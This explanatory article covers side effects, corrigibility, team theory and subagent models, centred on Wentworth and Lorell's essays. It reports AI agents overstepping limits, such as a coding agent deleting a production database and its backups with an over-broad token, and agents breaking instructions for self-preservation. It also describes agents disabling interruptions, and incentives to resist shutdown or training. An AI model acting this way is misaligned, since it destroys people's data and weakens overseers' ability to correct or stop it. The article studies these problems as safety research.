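# Subagent models of agency and avoiding side effects without precise goals

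## What is a side effect, and why is it hard to forbid?

In the study of artificial agents, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but its stated task did not call for. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a program that books meetings, or a person. Some side effects are welcome and most go unnoticed. Research focuses on the harmful ones, and especially on why they are hard to rule out in advance, when a designer can name the task but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone.

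*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example of a side effect, an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The robot isn't malfunctioning. Its objective rewards clean floors and has no term for vases, so breaking one doesn't reduce its reward, and saving even a little time is reason enough to do it.

If the designer adds a penalty for broken vases, the robot may still short out a socket or damage the walls. Each of these needs its own penalty, which someone has to think of beforehand. The designer wanted the robot to clean subject to common sense, but specified only the cleaning. Amodei and colleagues also argued that we should expect unplanned changes to do more harm than good on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them.

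In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) called the unwritten requirements implicit safety constraints and judged that writing them all out would be laborious and brittle. They illustrated the problem with a small grid on which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step. A box stands in the way. The short route pushes the box down to a place from which the agent can never bring it back, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where it remains movable. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Two learning algorithms became good at earning the visible points but did badly on the hidden score. That was almost guaranteed, since nothing the agents could observe counted against the short route, so the grid is better read as a clear statement of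 the problem than as a discovery about the algorithms.

Agents built on language models now produce less tidy cases. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, hit a credentials problem while working in a test environment. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it tried to fix the problem on its own, using an access token with far broader permissions than its purpose required, and deleted a storage volume that held a live database and its backups. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and the infrastructure was partly at fault because it required no confirmation.

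*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong record or writing to someone the user never meant to contact. Models that completed tasks about equally often differed almost fivefold in how often they did this. Violations were much more common on ambiguous requests (38.8% of runs) than on the rest (8.4% on average). Many of them may therefore come from misreading the request, which is a different fault from the robot's, since the robot understood its instructions.

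Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described something closer to the vase example in its 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents. It named recklessness, meaning harmful action in narrow pursuit of a task, as a recurring problem. Training can evidently reduce recklessness, since Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 than for the previous version.

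### Reward, policy and value

Most of the literature describes the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, sets out the basic loop. At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. In what follows, the reward depends only on the state and is written R(s). R∗ stands for what the designer really wants when that differs from the reward the agent receives, as with the hidden score in the gridworld.

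A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows the policy:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s

E is the average over what might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action *a* and then follows its policy. An optimal policy maximizes these values.

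*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how reward and value differ. In a version adapted to the cleaning robot, the robot starts in state 1, waiting for a mess, which appears with probability 1/100 per step. In state 2, it has fetched the vacuum cleaner and loses one point for the effort. In state 3, it has a clean floor and gains 20 points, then goes back to waiting. The robot has two actions, "move" and "stay".

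| State | Reward R(s) | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to | Value above that of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waiting | 0 | State 2 with probability 1/100, otherwise state 1 | State 1 | 0 |
| 2. Holding the vacuum | −1 | State 3 | State 2 | 18.6 |
| 3. Clean floor | 20 | State 1 | State 1 | 19.8 |

The last column assumes the best policy, which is to move whenever possible, and a γ very close to 1. Holding the vacuum has the lowest reward of any state but nearly the highest value, because the next state is a clean floor.

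We can add the vase by having each state also record whether it is standing, which makes six states instead of three, and leaving the reward unchanged. R is then the same whether the vase is whole or broken, and so is V, because the vase doesn't affect any later reward. If breaking it brings the clean floor one step sooner, the policy that breaks it has the higher value. An objective is indifferent to the vase when it assigns the same number to two states that differ for the people in the office.

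### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, or subgoal, only because it helps with another goal. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives eating chocolate for pleasure as an example of a terminal goal and getting into a car to drive somewhere as an example of an instrumental one. In the three-state example, the clean floor is the terminal goal and shows up in R, while the vacuum cleaner is instrumental and shows up only in V.

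Confusing the two can lead to bad results. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it may find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small confusion can cause this kind of failure. Suppose the designer notices that a robot holding a vacuum cleaner is generally about to do something useful, and gives state 2 a reward of 1 instead of the true −1. A robot that does its job collects 21 points per round, but a round lasts 102 steps on average, so it earns about 0.2 points per step. A robot that fetches the vacuum and then stands holding it forever earns 1 point per step. This is the best policy under the mistaken reward, but under the true reward it averages −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

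The paper proves a general version of this result for the three-state example. If the mistaken reward mixes in at least some fixed fraction of value, however small, then the best policy under it is the worst under the true reward, provided the terminal reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough. The theorem covers only this example. The paper also predicts trouble elsewhere when the rewarding state is hard to revisit and the useful but unrewarding one is easy to occupy, which is plausible but not yet shown.

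The mistake is also easy to make by accident. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people choose based on immediate reward, so it can treat eating vegetables as something she values for its own sake.

Richard Ngo questions whether the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals applies to real minds. In *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, he argues that human strategies become harder to change over time and give rise to further strategies. On this view, goals differ in how easily a mind could replace them, and there is no separate class of terminal goals. The two terms are safest to use for agents whose objective someone has written down.

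### Instrumental convergence and corrigibility

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many different terminal goals to make the same subgoals useful. For example, a cleaning robot and a robot that delivers the post both need a charged battery. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its standard form, building on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Its examples include survival, since an agent that still exists can continue working towards its goal, and keeping the goal unchanged, since an agent with a different goal would stop working towards the original one.

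Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences do not establish a version of the thesis strong enough to show that artificial agents would disempower humanity. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether current agents violate human instructions to do something more useful for certain goals, such as self-preservation. They counted 86 cases in 1,680 samples, or 5.1%. The tests deliberately used low stakes, so the figure is much better evidence about whether the tendency exists than about how far it would go.

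An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against the people who attempt them. A corrigible cleaning robot stops when someone presses its off switch, and does nothing to keep them from pressing it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements: the agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off; it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers; it repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them; and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

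Agents that maximise an objective do not have this property by default. In another gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the path to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route to press a button. Doing so earns more points on average, so an agent that maximises its score presses the button. Disabling the interruption is a side effect in the same sense as breaking the vase, since the task does not call for it and the reward has no term for it. But nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to disable interruptions, whereas the robot breaks a vase only if one is in its way.

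Soares and colleagues tried the obvious fix of rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is too low, the agent has reason to keep people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. In their simple model, a reward equal to what the agent could get by continuing to run removes both incentives, but they knew of no design that met all their requirements. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the problem also affects training, because an agent that has only partly learned a goal may have reason to avoid the updates that would teach it the rest.

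### Three ways to respond

One response is to specify the goal fully, so that R matches R∗ and accounts for the vase along with everything else. This remains an unsolved research problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists among its priorities the task of defining objectives without omitting important constraints or causing undesired side effects. Some researchers would rather specify less. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi replaces the whole of human morality with five objectives in strict order of priority, including deference, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself.

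Another response is to leave the goal incomplete and penalise any change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces a decade of such penalties, from crude measures of disruption to measures of what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Soares and colleagues raised an objection to penalties for deception that applies to remedies of this type in general. They argued that the agent still has its original reason to do the harmful thing, and gains a reason to search for a version that the penalty's definition misses. They compared such remedies to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

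The remaining response is to give the agent its own reason to care about what others need. Amodei and colleagues had already observed that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes, so the concern is harm to other agents' interests, and change is only a proxy for that harm. They thought practical systems that could model those interests were a long way off. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a January 2025 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, suggests that giving the agent such a reason may take almost no extra work, because an agent that pursues its task only as part of a larger effort, like a cook in a busy restaurant, already has a reason not to spoil what the rest of the effort requires.

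That would save designers a lot of work, since nobody would have to list the vases. But the agent's restraint would then depend on the larger effort, which somebody has to define. Designers who cannot list everything worth protecting may not be able to state that goal exactly either. It is an open question how well such restraint can work when they specify the goal only roughly, and whose vases it would protect.

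## What are subagents, and when do they share an objective?

The cook in the busy restaurant is a subagent, which here mainly means an agent pursuing one part of the objective of a larger agent or group.

The word has two other common uses. Some writers mean a part of a single mind, such as a desire for sleep that competes with a desire to finish work. Programmers usually mean a helper that an agent creates, as when a coding agent starts a second copy of itself to search some files and report back. A helper can be a fellow worker too, but only if it cares about the whole job. One that cares only about its search might delete files its creator still needs, much as the cleaning robot broke the vase. (A subgoal is also not the same thing as the agent pursuing it, which will matter later.)

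### Teams with a single payoff

Economists have had a theory of teams since Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Marschak and Roy Radner later defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Levenson (2011), in *The Economic Analysis of Teams*, compares this with a looser definition by Bengt Holmström, which requires only that the members' work be related. Cooks who share a kitchen but earn bonuses for their own dishes are a team only in Holmström's sense, and each has a motive to keep the best knives from the others.

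In his dictionary entry on teams, Radner (2018) adds that the members also have common beliefs. They differ in which decisions they control, and they may differ in what they know. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) gives the usual formal version. Let ξ be the true state of the world. Member *i* observes only a signal yᵢ, which depends on ξ, and follows a rule γᵢ that turns the signal into an action. If r is the payoff that all the members receive, the team wants the rules that maximise

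J(γ₁, …, γₙ) = E[ r(ξ, γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ)) ]

The members share a single objective, J, so they have nothing to bargain over, but they lack information. Suppose that one customer in twenty has a nut allergy, and only the waiter knows which. A nut cake is worth 10 to the restaurant if the customer can eat it and −100 if not, while a plain cake is always worth 8. Without the waiter's information, the cook should always bake the plain cake, because the nut cake is worth only 4.5 on average. If the waiter tells her about allergies, she can bake the right cake each time, and the average rises to 9.9. The waiter needs no incentive beyond J to tell her, and he should do so whenever telling her reduces the restaurant's payoff by less than 1.9.

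A shared payoff also need not reflect the preferences of everyone who shares it. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers an organisation whose payoff function reflects the preferences of its head. Its members can work together perfectly towards a goal that only the head would have chosen.

Decentralised decision processes extend the model to many time steps. They use the same loop of states, actions and rewards as before, except that several agents act at once, all receive the same reward, and each sees only its own observations. This makes planning much harder than for a single agent, which can work backwards from the value of later states (dynamic programming). In a team, the cook's best action depends on what the waiter will do, and that depends on what he has seen, which she doesn't know.

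*Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) describes one way round the difficulty, which is to analyse the problem as if an imaginary coordinator were solving it. The coordinator knows only what the members all know in common, and gives each member a rule for using whatever else that member knows. For a class of problems in which members act in sequence, *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) proves that each member can work out the same solution a manager would.

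Even so, agents who want exactly the same outcome can get in each other's way. Suppose a cook is carrying a cake out of the kitchen while a waiter brings in a stack of plates. The kitchen has two doors that neither person can see through. The cook is nearer the left door and the waiter is nearer the right. Both care only about the restaurant, so each cell of the table needs only one number.

| | Waiter takes the left door | Waiter takes the right door |
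|---|---|---|
| **Cook takes the left door** | 0 (they collide) | 10 |
| **Cook takes the right door** | 6 | 0 (they collide) |

The two do best if each takes the nearer door. But if each habitually takes the farther door, neither can improve the outcome alone, because they collide if only one switches. Team theorists call such a habit person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can raise their shared objective, J, by changing only their own rule. It is not team-optimal, because the two could raise J by changing together.

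They can do even worse without a habit. If each randomly takes the nearer door three times in eight, neither can gain by changing those odds alone, yet they collide 47% of the time and average only 3.75. The smashed plates are a side effect that neither wanted. A shared objective removes the motive for such harm, but the cook and the waiter still need a convention, or a warning shouted through the door, to coordinate.

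### When objectives overlap only in part

Agents that work side by side often act for different people. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this with principals, who have preferences over outcomes, and agents, who act on their behalf. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, with a payoff of 6, and a beachfront road, with a payoff of 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront road.

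Each car is better off on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4, the best available. The ideal would be 6, but that would require each car to have the autobahn to itself. Better coordination could raise the average from 3 to 4, but the remaining gap to 6 comes from the conflict between their objectives.

To measure how far objectives agree, Sourbut and colleagues first put them on a common footing, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change what it prefers. They shift each utility function and rescale it to length 1. In the version they used for their experiments, the shift makes its average over outcomes zero. If u is the agent's rescaled utility function and û its principal's, then

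individual alignment = 1 − ½ ‖û − u‖

where the bars stand for distance. The result is 1 when the two have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. For a group of agents,

collective alignment = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ ‖μ − uᵢ‖

Here wᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the total strength of preference before rescaling, and μ is the average of the uᵢ weighted by wᵢ. The cook and the waiter score 1, and the two cars score about 0.35.

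Besides alignment, Sourbut and colleagues define collective capability, which measures how much better a group does than its worst stable pattern of play. When the cook and the waiter use the farther doors, they are perfectly aligned but lack collective capability.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents who share almost all of an objective are not guaranteed to behave almost like a team. As collective alignment approaches 1, the unavoidable loss from conflict shrinks to zero. But they also construct a family of games in which alignment approaches 1, every agent serves its principal perfectly, and only one stable pattern of play exists, yet the group loses nearly everything it could have gained.

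The traveller's dilemma, an older puzzle from game theory, shows how this can happen. Two people each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, except that whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other person gets 2 less. Both would be happy with 100 each. But naming 99 against 100 pays 101, naming 98 against 99 pays 100, and so on until both name 2. A difference of at most 4 between their payoffs is enough to leave each of them with 98 less than if both had named 100.

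The proof shows that such games exist but gives no reason to think they are common. In randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, the principals did better on average as alignment rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Levenson reports that among service technicians at Xerox, teams with group rewards and individuals with individual rewards both outperformed arrangements that mixed the two. This suggests that a little private interest may do disproportionate damage in some workplaces.

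### Committees with a veto

A group whose members disagree can still act as one agent if it has a rule for reaching decisions. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) studied the rule that every member must accept a change. He began with an agent that has a pepperoni pizza and won't swap it for mushroom, but wouldn't swap mushroom for pepperoni either. Its preferences are incomplete, which means that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, since an indifferent agent would make a free swap in either direction. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushroom, and either could block a swap.

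Wentworth argued that a committee of this sort can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. (If they did, someone could charge the agent for a series of swaps that brought it back to where it started.) The committee may need more than two members. We can place the options in a space where each dimension is one member's utility, and the agent accepts a move only if it goes down in no dimension. The smallest number of dimensions that works, called the order dimension, is the number of members the committee needs. An agent may behave like a committee without actually containing separate parts that want different things.

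Wentworth mainly applied the committee model to systems whose choices depend on their history. Traders in a market accept only trades that don't make them worse off, and each trade changes who holds the wealth, which changes the trades they will accept next. Two markets with the same prices can therefore behave differently. The model covers such cases, although Wentworth left uncertainty out of it. In a comment on the essay, one reader interpreted unanimity less literally, as requiring that no member strong enough to block a decision objects to it.

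Researchers have also studied incomplete preferences as a route to corrigibility. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that have no preference between any short run and any long one. The hope is that such an agent would not give anything up to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, then argued that veto committees tend not to last, because their members can gain by signing contracts. In their example, John and David choose pizzas together and have these utilities:

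| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose John and David expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and, on other evenings, 40 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to stop vetoing the swaps he dislikes. In return, they toss a coin when they sign, and David gives up his own veto if it lands heads. On average, they gain 20 anchovy evenings and lose 20, so overall 20 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings. Each man expects to be better off by 20. Wentworth and Lorell argued that the members will keep signing such contracts until the group has a complete ranking and acts like a single agent with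 one utility function.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges gaps in this argument. The members need similar beliefs about which offers are coming, their bargaining must not break down, and the contract has to cope with values that change as time runs out. A comment beneath the essay points out that the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any swap that some member ranks as a step down, without looking ahead. An agent that plans ahead might avoid the losses without completing its preferences. That seems right, so the essay shows an incentive to complete them under one decision rule, rather than a tendency that every such agent must have.

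A contract also exposes a member to possible loss. While John has a veto, no swap can leave him worse off. After he signs, he gains on average, but if the coin lands tails, he has given up his veto and gets nothing in return.

### Adding, multiplying and vetoing

A group can also combine its members' utilities for each option into one number and choose the option with the highest number. The formula it uses can change which option it chooses, even with two members and three options.

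| | First member | Second member | Sum | Product | Would both accept it in place of the status quo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | – |
| Option x | 10 | 3 | 13 | 30 | No |
| Option y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | Yes |

Option x has the highest sum, because the first member gains more than the second loses. Option y has the highest product, because multiplying favours even divisions. A veto committee accepts y but rejects x, because x would take the second member from 5 to 3.

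Multiplying utilities protects the second member only while y is available. If the choice is between x and the status quo, x has the higher product, 30 to 25, and the second member ends up worse off. A standard fix is to multiply gains over the status quo and consider only options in which nobody's gain is negative, which adds the veto explicitly.

The sum has a different weakness, since it depends on how we compare one person's utility with another's. If we double all the second member's numbers, which changes none of her preferences, the sums become 15, 16 and 18, and y has the highest. The sum also doesn't account for fairness as such. If two people get the same utility from every slice of a cake, all divisions of it have the same sum, including the one in which somebody gets nothing.

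Vetoes avoid the problem of comparison, but they make the outcome depend heavily on where the group starts. Had it started at x, the first member would have blocked both y and the old status quo, and the second member would have been stuck at 3. A veto can also block an enormous gain for one member to spare another a trivial loss. If the members can pay each other, they can do better than under any of these rules. The first member could accept x and hand over 3.5, leaving both with 6.5, which each prefers to y. As in the contract argument, this leads the group back to the option with the highest sum.

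All three methods count only the members. If the restaurant's deliveries block a taxi driver's street, the driver still has no utility in the table and no veto.

### Agents made of agents

A restaurant is itself a sort of agent, and it may be part of a larger one, such as a chain. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. He treats a group as an agent when ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it does, which is often true of a corporation and rarely true of a crowd in a shopping centre. A group can have some agency but much less than its members, as a university's tea appreciation society does.

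Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole is the same kind of mathematical object as its parts. Voting fails this requirement if it combines agents into a contract rather than another agent. The objects must also represent goals and beliefs, and they must describe conflict between layers, such as when a company gains at the expense of its staff or tries to make them more loyal. He would eventually like to state what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. So far he offers no theory that meets these requirements.

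In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent every agent, large or small, as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent favours the outcomes it makes likely, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training a language model amounts to maximising the log-probability of its training text.

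Linear pooling and logarithmic pooling are two ways of combining agents. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so if utility is the logarithm of probability, logarithmic pooling takes a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

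Suppose two cooks both strongly favour chocolate cake but disagree about the alternatives. The last column of the table below shows the first cook's expected utility if the kitchen bakes according to each row.

| | Chocolate | Lemon | Carrot | First cook's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cook alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Second cook alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.533 |
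| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool leaves both cooks better off than they were alone, while the linear pool leaves both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and for some sets of agents no choice of weights benefits every member.

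The measure of benefit is a little odd. By her own utilities, the first cook would be happiest if the kitchen baked only chocolate cake, so even working alone, she falls short of her ideal because she bakes lemon 9% of the time. She gains from the pool because it bakes chocolate more often than she does alone. This measure is reasonable for scoring predictions but less convincing as an account of wanting.

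The model meets Kulveit's requirement that wholes and parts be the same kind of object, since pooling distributions yields another distribution. But it leaves out most of what he wants to say about conflict. The weights are given in advance, so the members don't bargain over them, and the analysis covers a single moment, so no member can break an agreement or plan to win the next one. The model also can't identify which parts an agent really has. Any distribution can be split into any number of different components, and Lee and colleagues say that these need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

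One of their theorems shows that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own parts loses, even though the parts combine to give exactly the original agent. For example, a person who joins a productive team may be better off by her own standards, while the part of her that wants to sleep is worse off. Agents that share an objective can therefore still contain parts that have reason to work against it.

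## Why would an instrumental goal discourage side effects?

Suppose someone wants to bake a chocolate cake and will never want anything else. Once the cake is done, she doesn't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs end up on the floor. But she has only eggs, milk and flour, so she first has to go to the shop for cocoa powder. If she breaks the eggs in her rush to get there, or the oven melts while she is out, she can't bake the cake.

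Wentworth and Lorell open *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* with this baker. Her terminal goal is the cake, and it puts no limits on what happens to the kitchen afterwards. She wants cocoa only for the cake, which also needs eggs and an oven, so her instrumental goal of getting cocoa comes with limits that Wentworth and Lorell call implicit constraints. An agent pursuing one instrumental goal has reason not to make its other instrumental goals much harder.

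Breaking the vase changed neither the cleaning robot's reward nor the value of its situation. Broken eggs don't change the baker's immediate reward either, since only a finished cake counts, but they lower the value of her situation because they make a finished cake less likely. If she chooses actions by their value, nobody has to add a penalty for broken eggs. A robot rewarded only for holding cocoa would have no reason to avoid breaking the eggs, just as the cleaning robot had no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

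The baker's restraint is limited. She can waste any eggs she is sure she won't need, and once the cake is out of the oven she can waste the rest.

### From one cake to a restaurant

Now suppose she is a chef who cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. Baking it is an instrumental goal, so she can no longer let the oven melt when the cake is done.

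The chef also knows less than the baker about what to protect, because the baker could work from her recipe, while the chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow. Suppose using up the last of the cream would improve today's cake slightly, and the restaurant would gain 1. There is a one in ten chance that somebody will order a dish that needs cream before the next delivery, and the restaurant would lose 30 by disappointing that customer. The average loss from using the cream is therefore 3, which is more than the gain of 1, so she should leave it in the fridge even though it will probably go to waste.

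So the chef has reason to spare resources that other dishes may need, especially those that nearly every dish requires, such as clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who wanted only her own cake would grab those first, which is why instrumental convergence is usually considered bad news in AI safety. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a chef who works for the restaurant should instead keep plates and counter space available, because everyone needs them, and should wipe down a counter whenever she can do so more easily than her colleagues. Wentworth and Lorell stress that the agent's design needs no "special sauce" for this.

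The other chefs also need to know what she is doing. If she uses half a box of eggs, she should put the rest back where her colleagues will look, or tell them where she left them. She therefore has reason to be predictable and to make her actions visible. To some extent, she can choose between the two. If she always uses the same shelf, she doesn't need to tell anyone, but she should tell them if she moves the eggs to a new one.

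These two constraints cover harm that a penalty for damaged or missing objects would miss. If she leaves the eggs in a strange place, she hasn't broken or used up anything, but a colleague may still spend ten minutes searching for them.

### How close does this come to corrigibility?

Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds a lot like corrigibility. For example, if somebody cancels the order, the chef stops baking because a cake that nobody wants doesn't help the restaurant. The baker whose terminal goal is the cake has reason to carry on, and perhaps to keep the cancellation from reaching the kitchen. Max Harms, who has also written about corrigibility, agreed in a comment on the essay that whatever part of a mind pursues the terminal goal must be able to abort or modify the work of the parts that pursue subgoals.

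But the chef stops because she can see that stopping is good for the restaurant. If a manager cancels a profitable order by mistake, she has reason to argue with him, and going behind his back might serve the restaurant even better. An agent drops an instrumental goal when pursuing it would hurt the larger goal it serves, but drops it at a person's request only if it thinks that obeying serves the larger goal. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues described it, requires the agent to accept correction even when it thinks that doing so doesn't serve its goal.

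### Good tools

Wentworth and Lorell had been working towards this idea since at least 2024, when they proposed in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* that a thing is corrigible to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool. They gave the screwdriver as a central example.

Their companion essay, *What is a Tool?* (2024), starts with how people plan. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas may choose the main roads and leave the rest for later, such as where to buy petrol, which exits to take in Bakersfield and whether to visit the museum in Boron. These gaps cause no trouble as long as the driver can fill each one without revisiting the others. Where the driver buys petrol hardly affects whether to visit the museum, except through a few shared quantities such as time. Wentworth and Lorell call this property modularity.

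Many plans have similar gaps, such as a screw that has to be removed, and a tool makes a whole family of these gaps easy to fill. The maker of a screwdriver can't know which project a given screw belongs to, so the screwdriver has to work without disturbing the rest of the project. A screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back may turn screws well, but a carpenter can't use it in a wooden house. Wentworth and Lorell also imagine one that switches the lights on and off, makes the nearby grass grow faster and posts pictures of the user's hand to Instagram. These effects are less dangerous, but each is a nuisance for some other part of the user's life.

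A good tool also lets its user see how the job is going and change course. A drill that gives no feedback when the resistance suddenly rises will strip screws and crack wood. Wentworth and Lorell left visibility and correctability out of the definition of a tool, but treated them as requirements of nearly every job in practice. In the restaurant, visibility matters for a more specific reason, because other people are working in the same kitchen.

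A footnote to the 2024 essay already contains the core of the argument about the baker. Someone who says her goal is to buy yoghurt also means she would rather not spend all her savings, die on the way or turn Japan into computer hardware. She leaves these conditions unstated because the errand is obviously part of a larger plan. An outermost objective isn't part of a larger plan, so nothing supplies the conditions.

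The chef in the restaurant example has a reason to avoid side effects. A screwdriver has no goals, and it lacks side effects because people design and buy screwdrivers that lack them. Comparing an AI system to a screwdriver therefore shows how we would like the system to behave, but doesn't explain why a system with goals of its own would behave that way.

The restaurant example also has nobody above the chefs who corresponds to the user of a tool. Wentworth and Lorell gave that user the hardest part of the work, which is deciding what to want and which parts of the problem to hand over. They concluded that nobody could ask even a very powerful corrigible system to "solve alignment" while still confused about what that involves. Harms wished that the restaurant had an owner who steered the chefs, and thought that denying the need for one was a big enough step that it should be stated explicitly.

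Wentworth and Lorell also left open exactly what counts as a side effect of using a tool. On their account, a side effect is one that could interfere with parts of the plan outside the subproblem at hand, so what counts depends on how people divide problems into subproblems. They expect different people to do this in similar ways, but they have not shown it.

### Subgoals and the agents that pursue them

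Harms first read the restaurant argument as a claim about subagents, but Wentworth replied in the comments that he was thinking about subgoals. He pictures each instrumental goal as an optimisation problem, a search for the best option under conditions that keep the solution from interfering with other subgoals. The chef's errand might then be "get cocoa, but leave the eggs, the oven and enough money for flour". These conditions stay the same whether she goes herself, sends an apprentice or orders from a website. Wentworth told another commenter that researchers could therefore study corrigibility by looking at how problems break into parts, without studying the agents that work on the parts.

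Harms answered that he had always thought of corrigibility as a property of agents and didn't really know what a corrigible goal would be. To check that he had understood, he described an agent that builds factories to make paperclips. While it builds, it needs to avoid ruining its ability to make paperclips. It could check each action against the final goal, which Harms called forward-checking. Or it could restrict the building work in advance to local, reversible changes, and then build without thinking about paperclips.

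Restrictions have an advantage when an agent pursues many subgoals at once, because the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. If ten builders each have ten possible actions, there are ten billion joint plans. Wentworth said Harms had understood him exactly.

Harms still doubted that agents would rely on restrictions much. He expected forward-checking to be more common in simple settings, and he thought that constraints were usually either brittle or crippling. A ban on irreversible changes, for example, might leave a loophole that a clever agent could exploit, or it might stop the agent from cracking an egg. He preferred an agent with a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, which stops and asks the person it works for when it may be going outside that range. Wentworth replied that he didn't particularly expect hard constraints either, and had used them to illustrate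 the idea. (The same discussion produced a version in which an agent pays a price for getting in the way.)

The conditions attached to the subgoal describe considerate behaviour, but they don't give the agent a reason to behave that way. Wentworth's reply doesn't address this limitation. If the apprentice cares only about cocoa, he will treat "leave enough money for flour" as an obstacle, and he may look for a way to satisfy the wording while spending the money.

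Wentworth came closest to describing that reason when another commenter asked whether the proposal meant making an agent unsure which goals it will want to pursue next. He said that uncertainty was part of it, but that the central idea, in subagent terms, was for the agent to act as though other subagents around it were also working towards its terminal goal. Even a baker alone in her kitchen could do this by putting the eggs back where a colleague would look for them.

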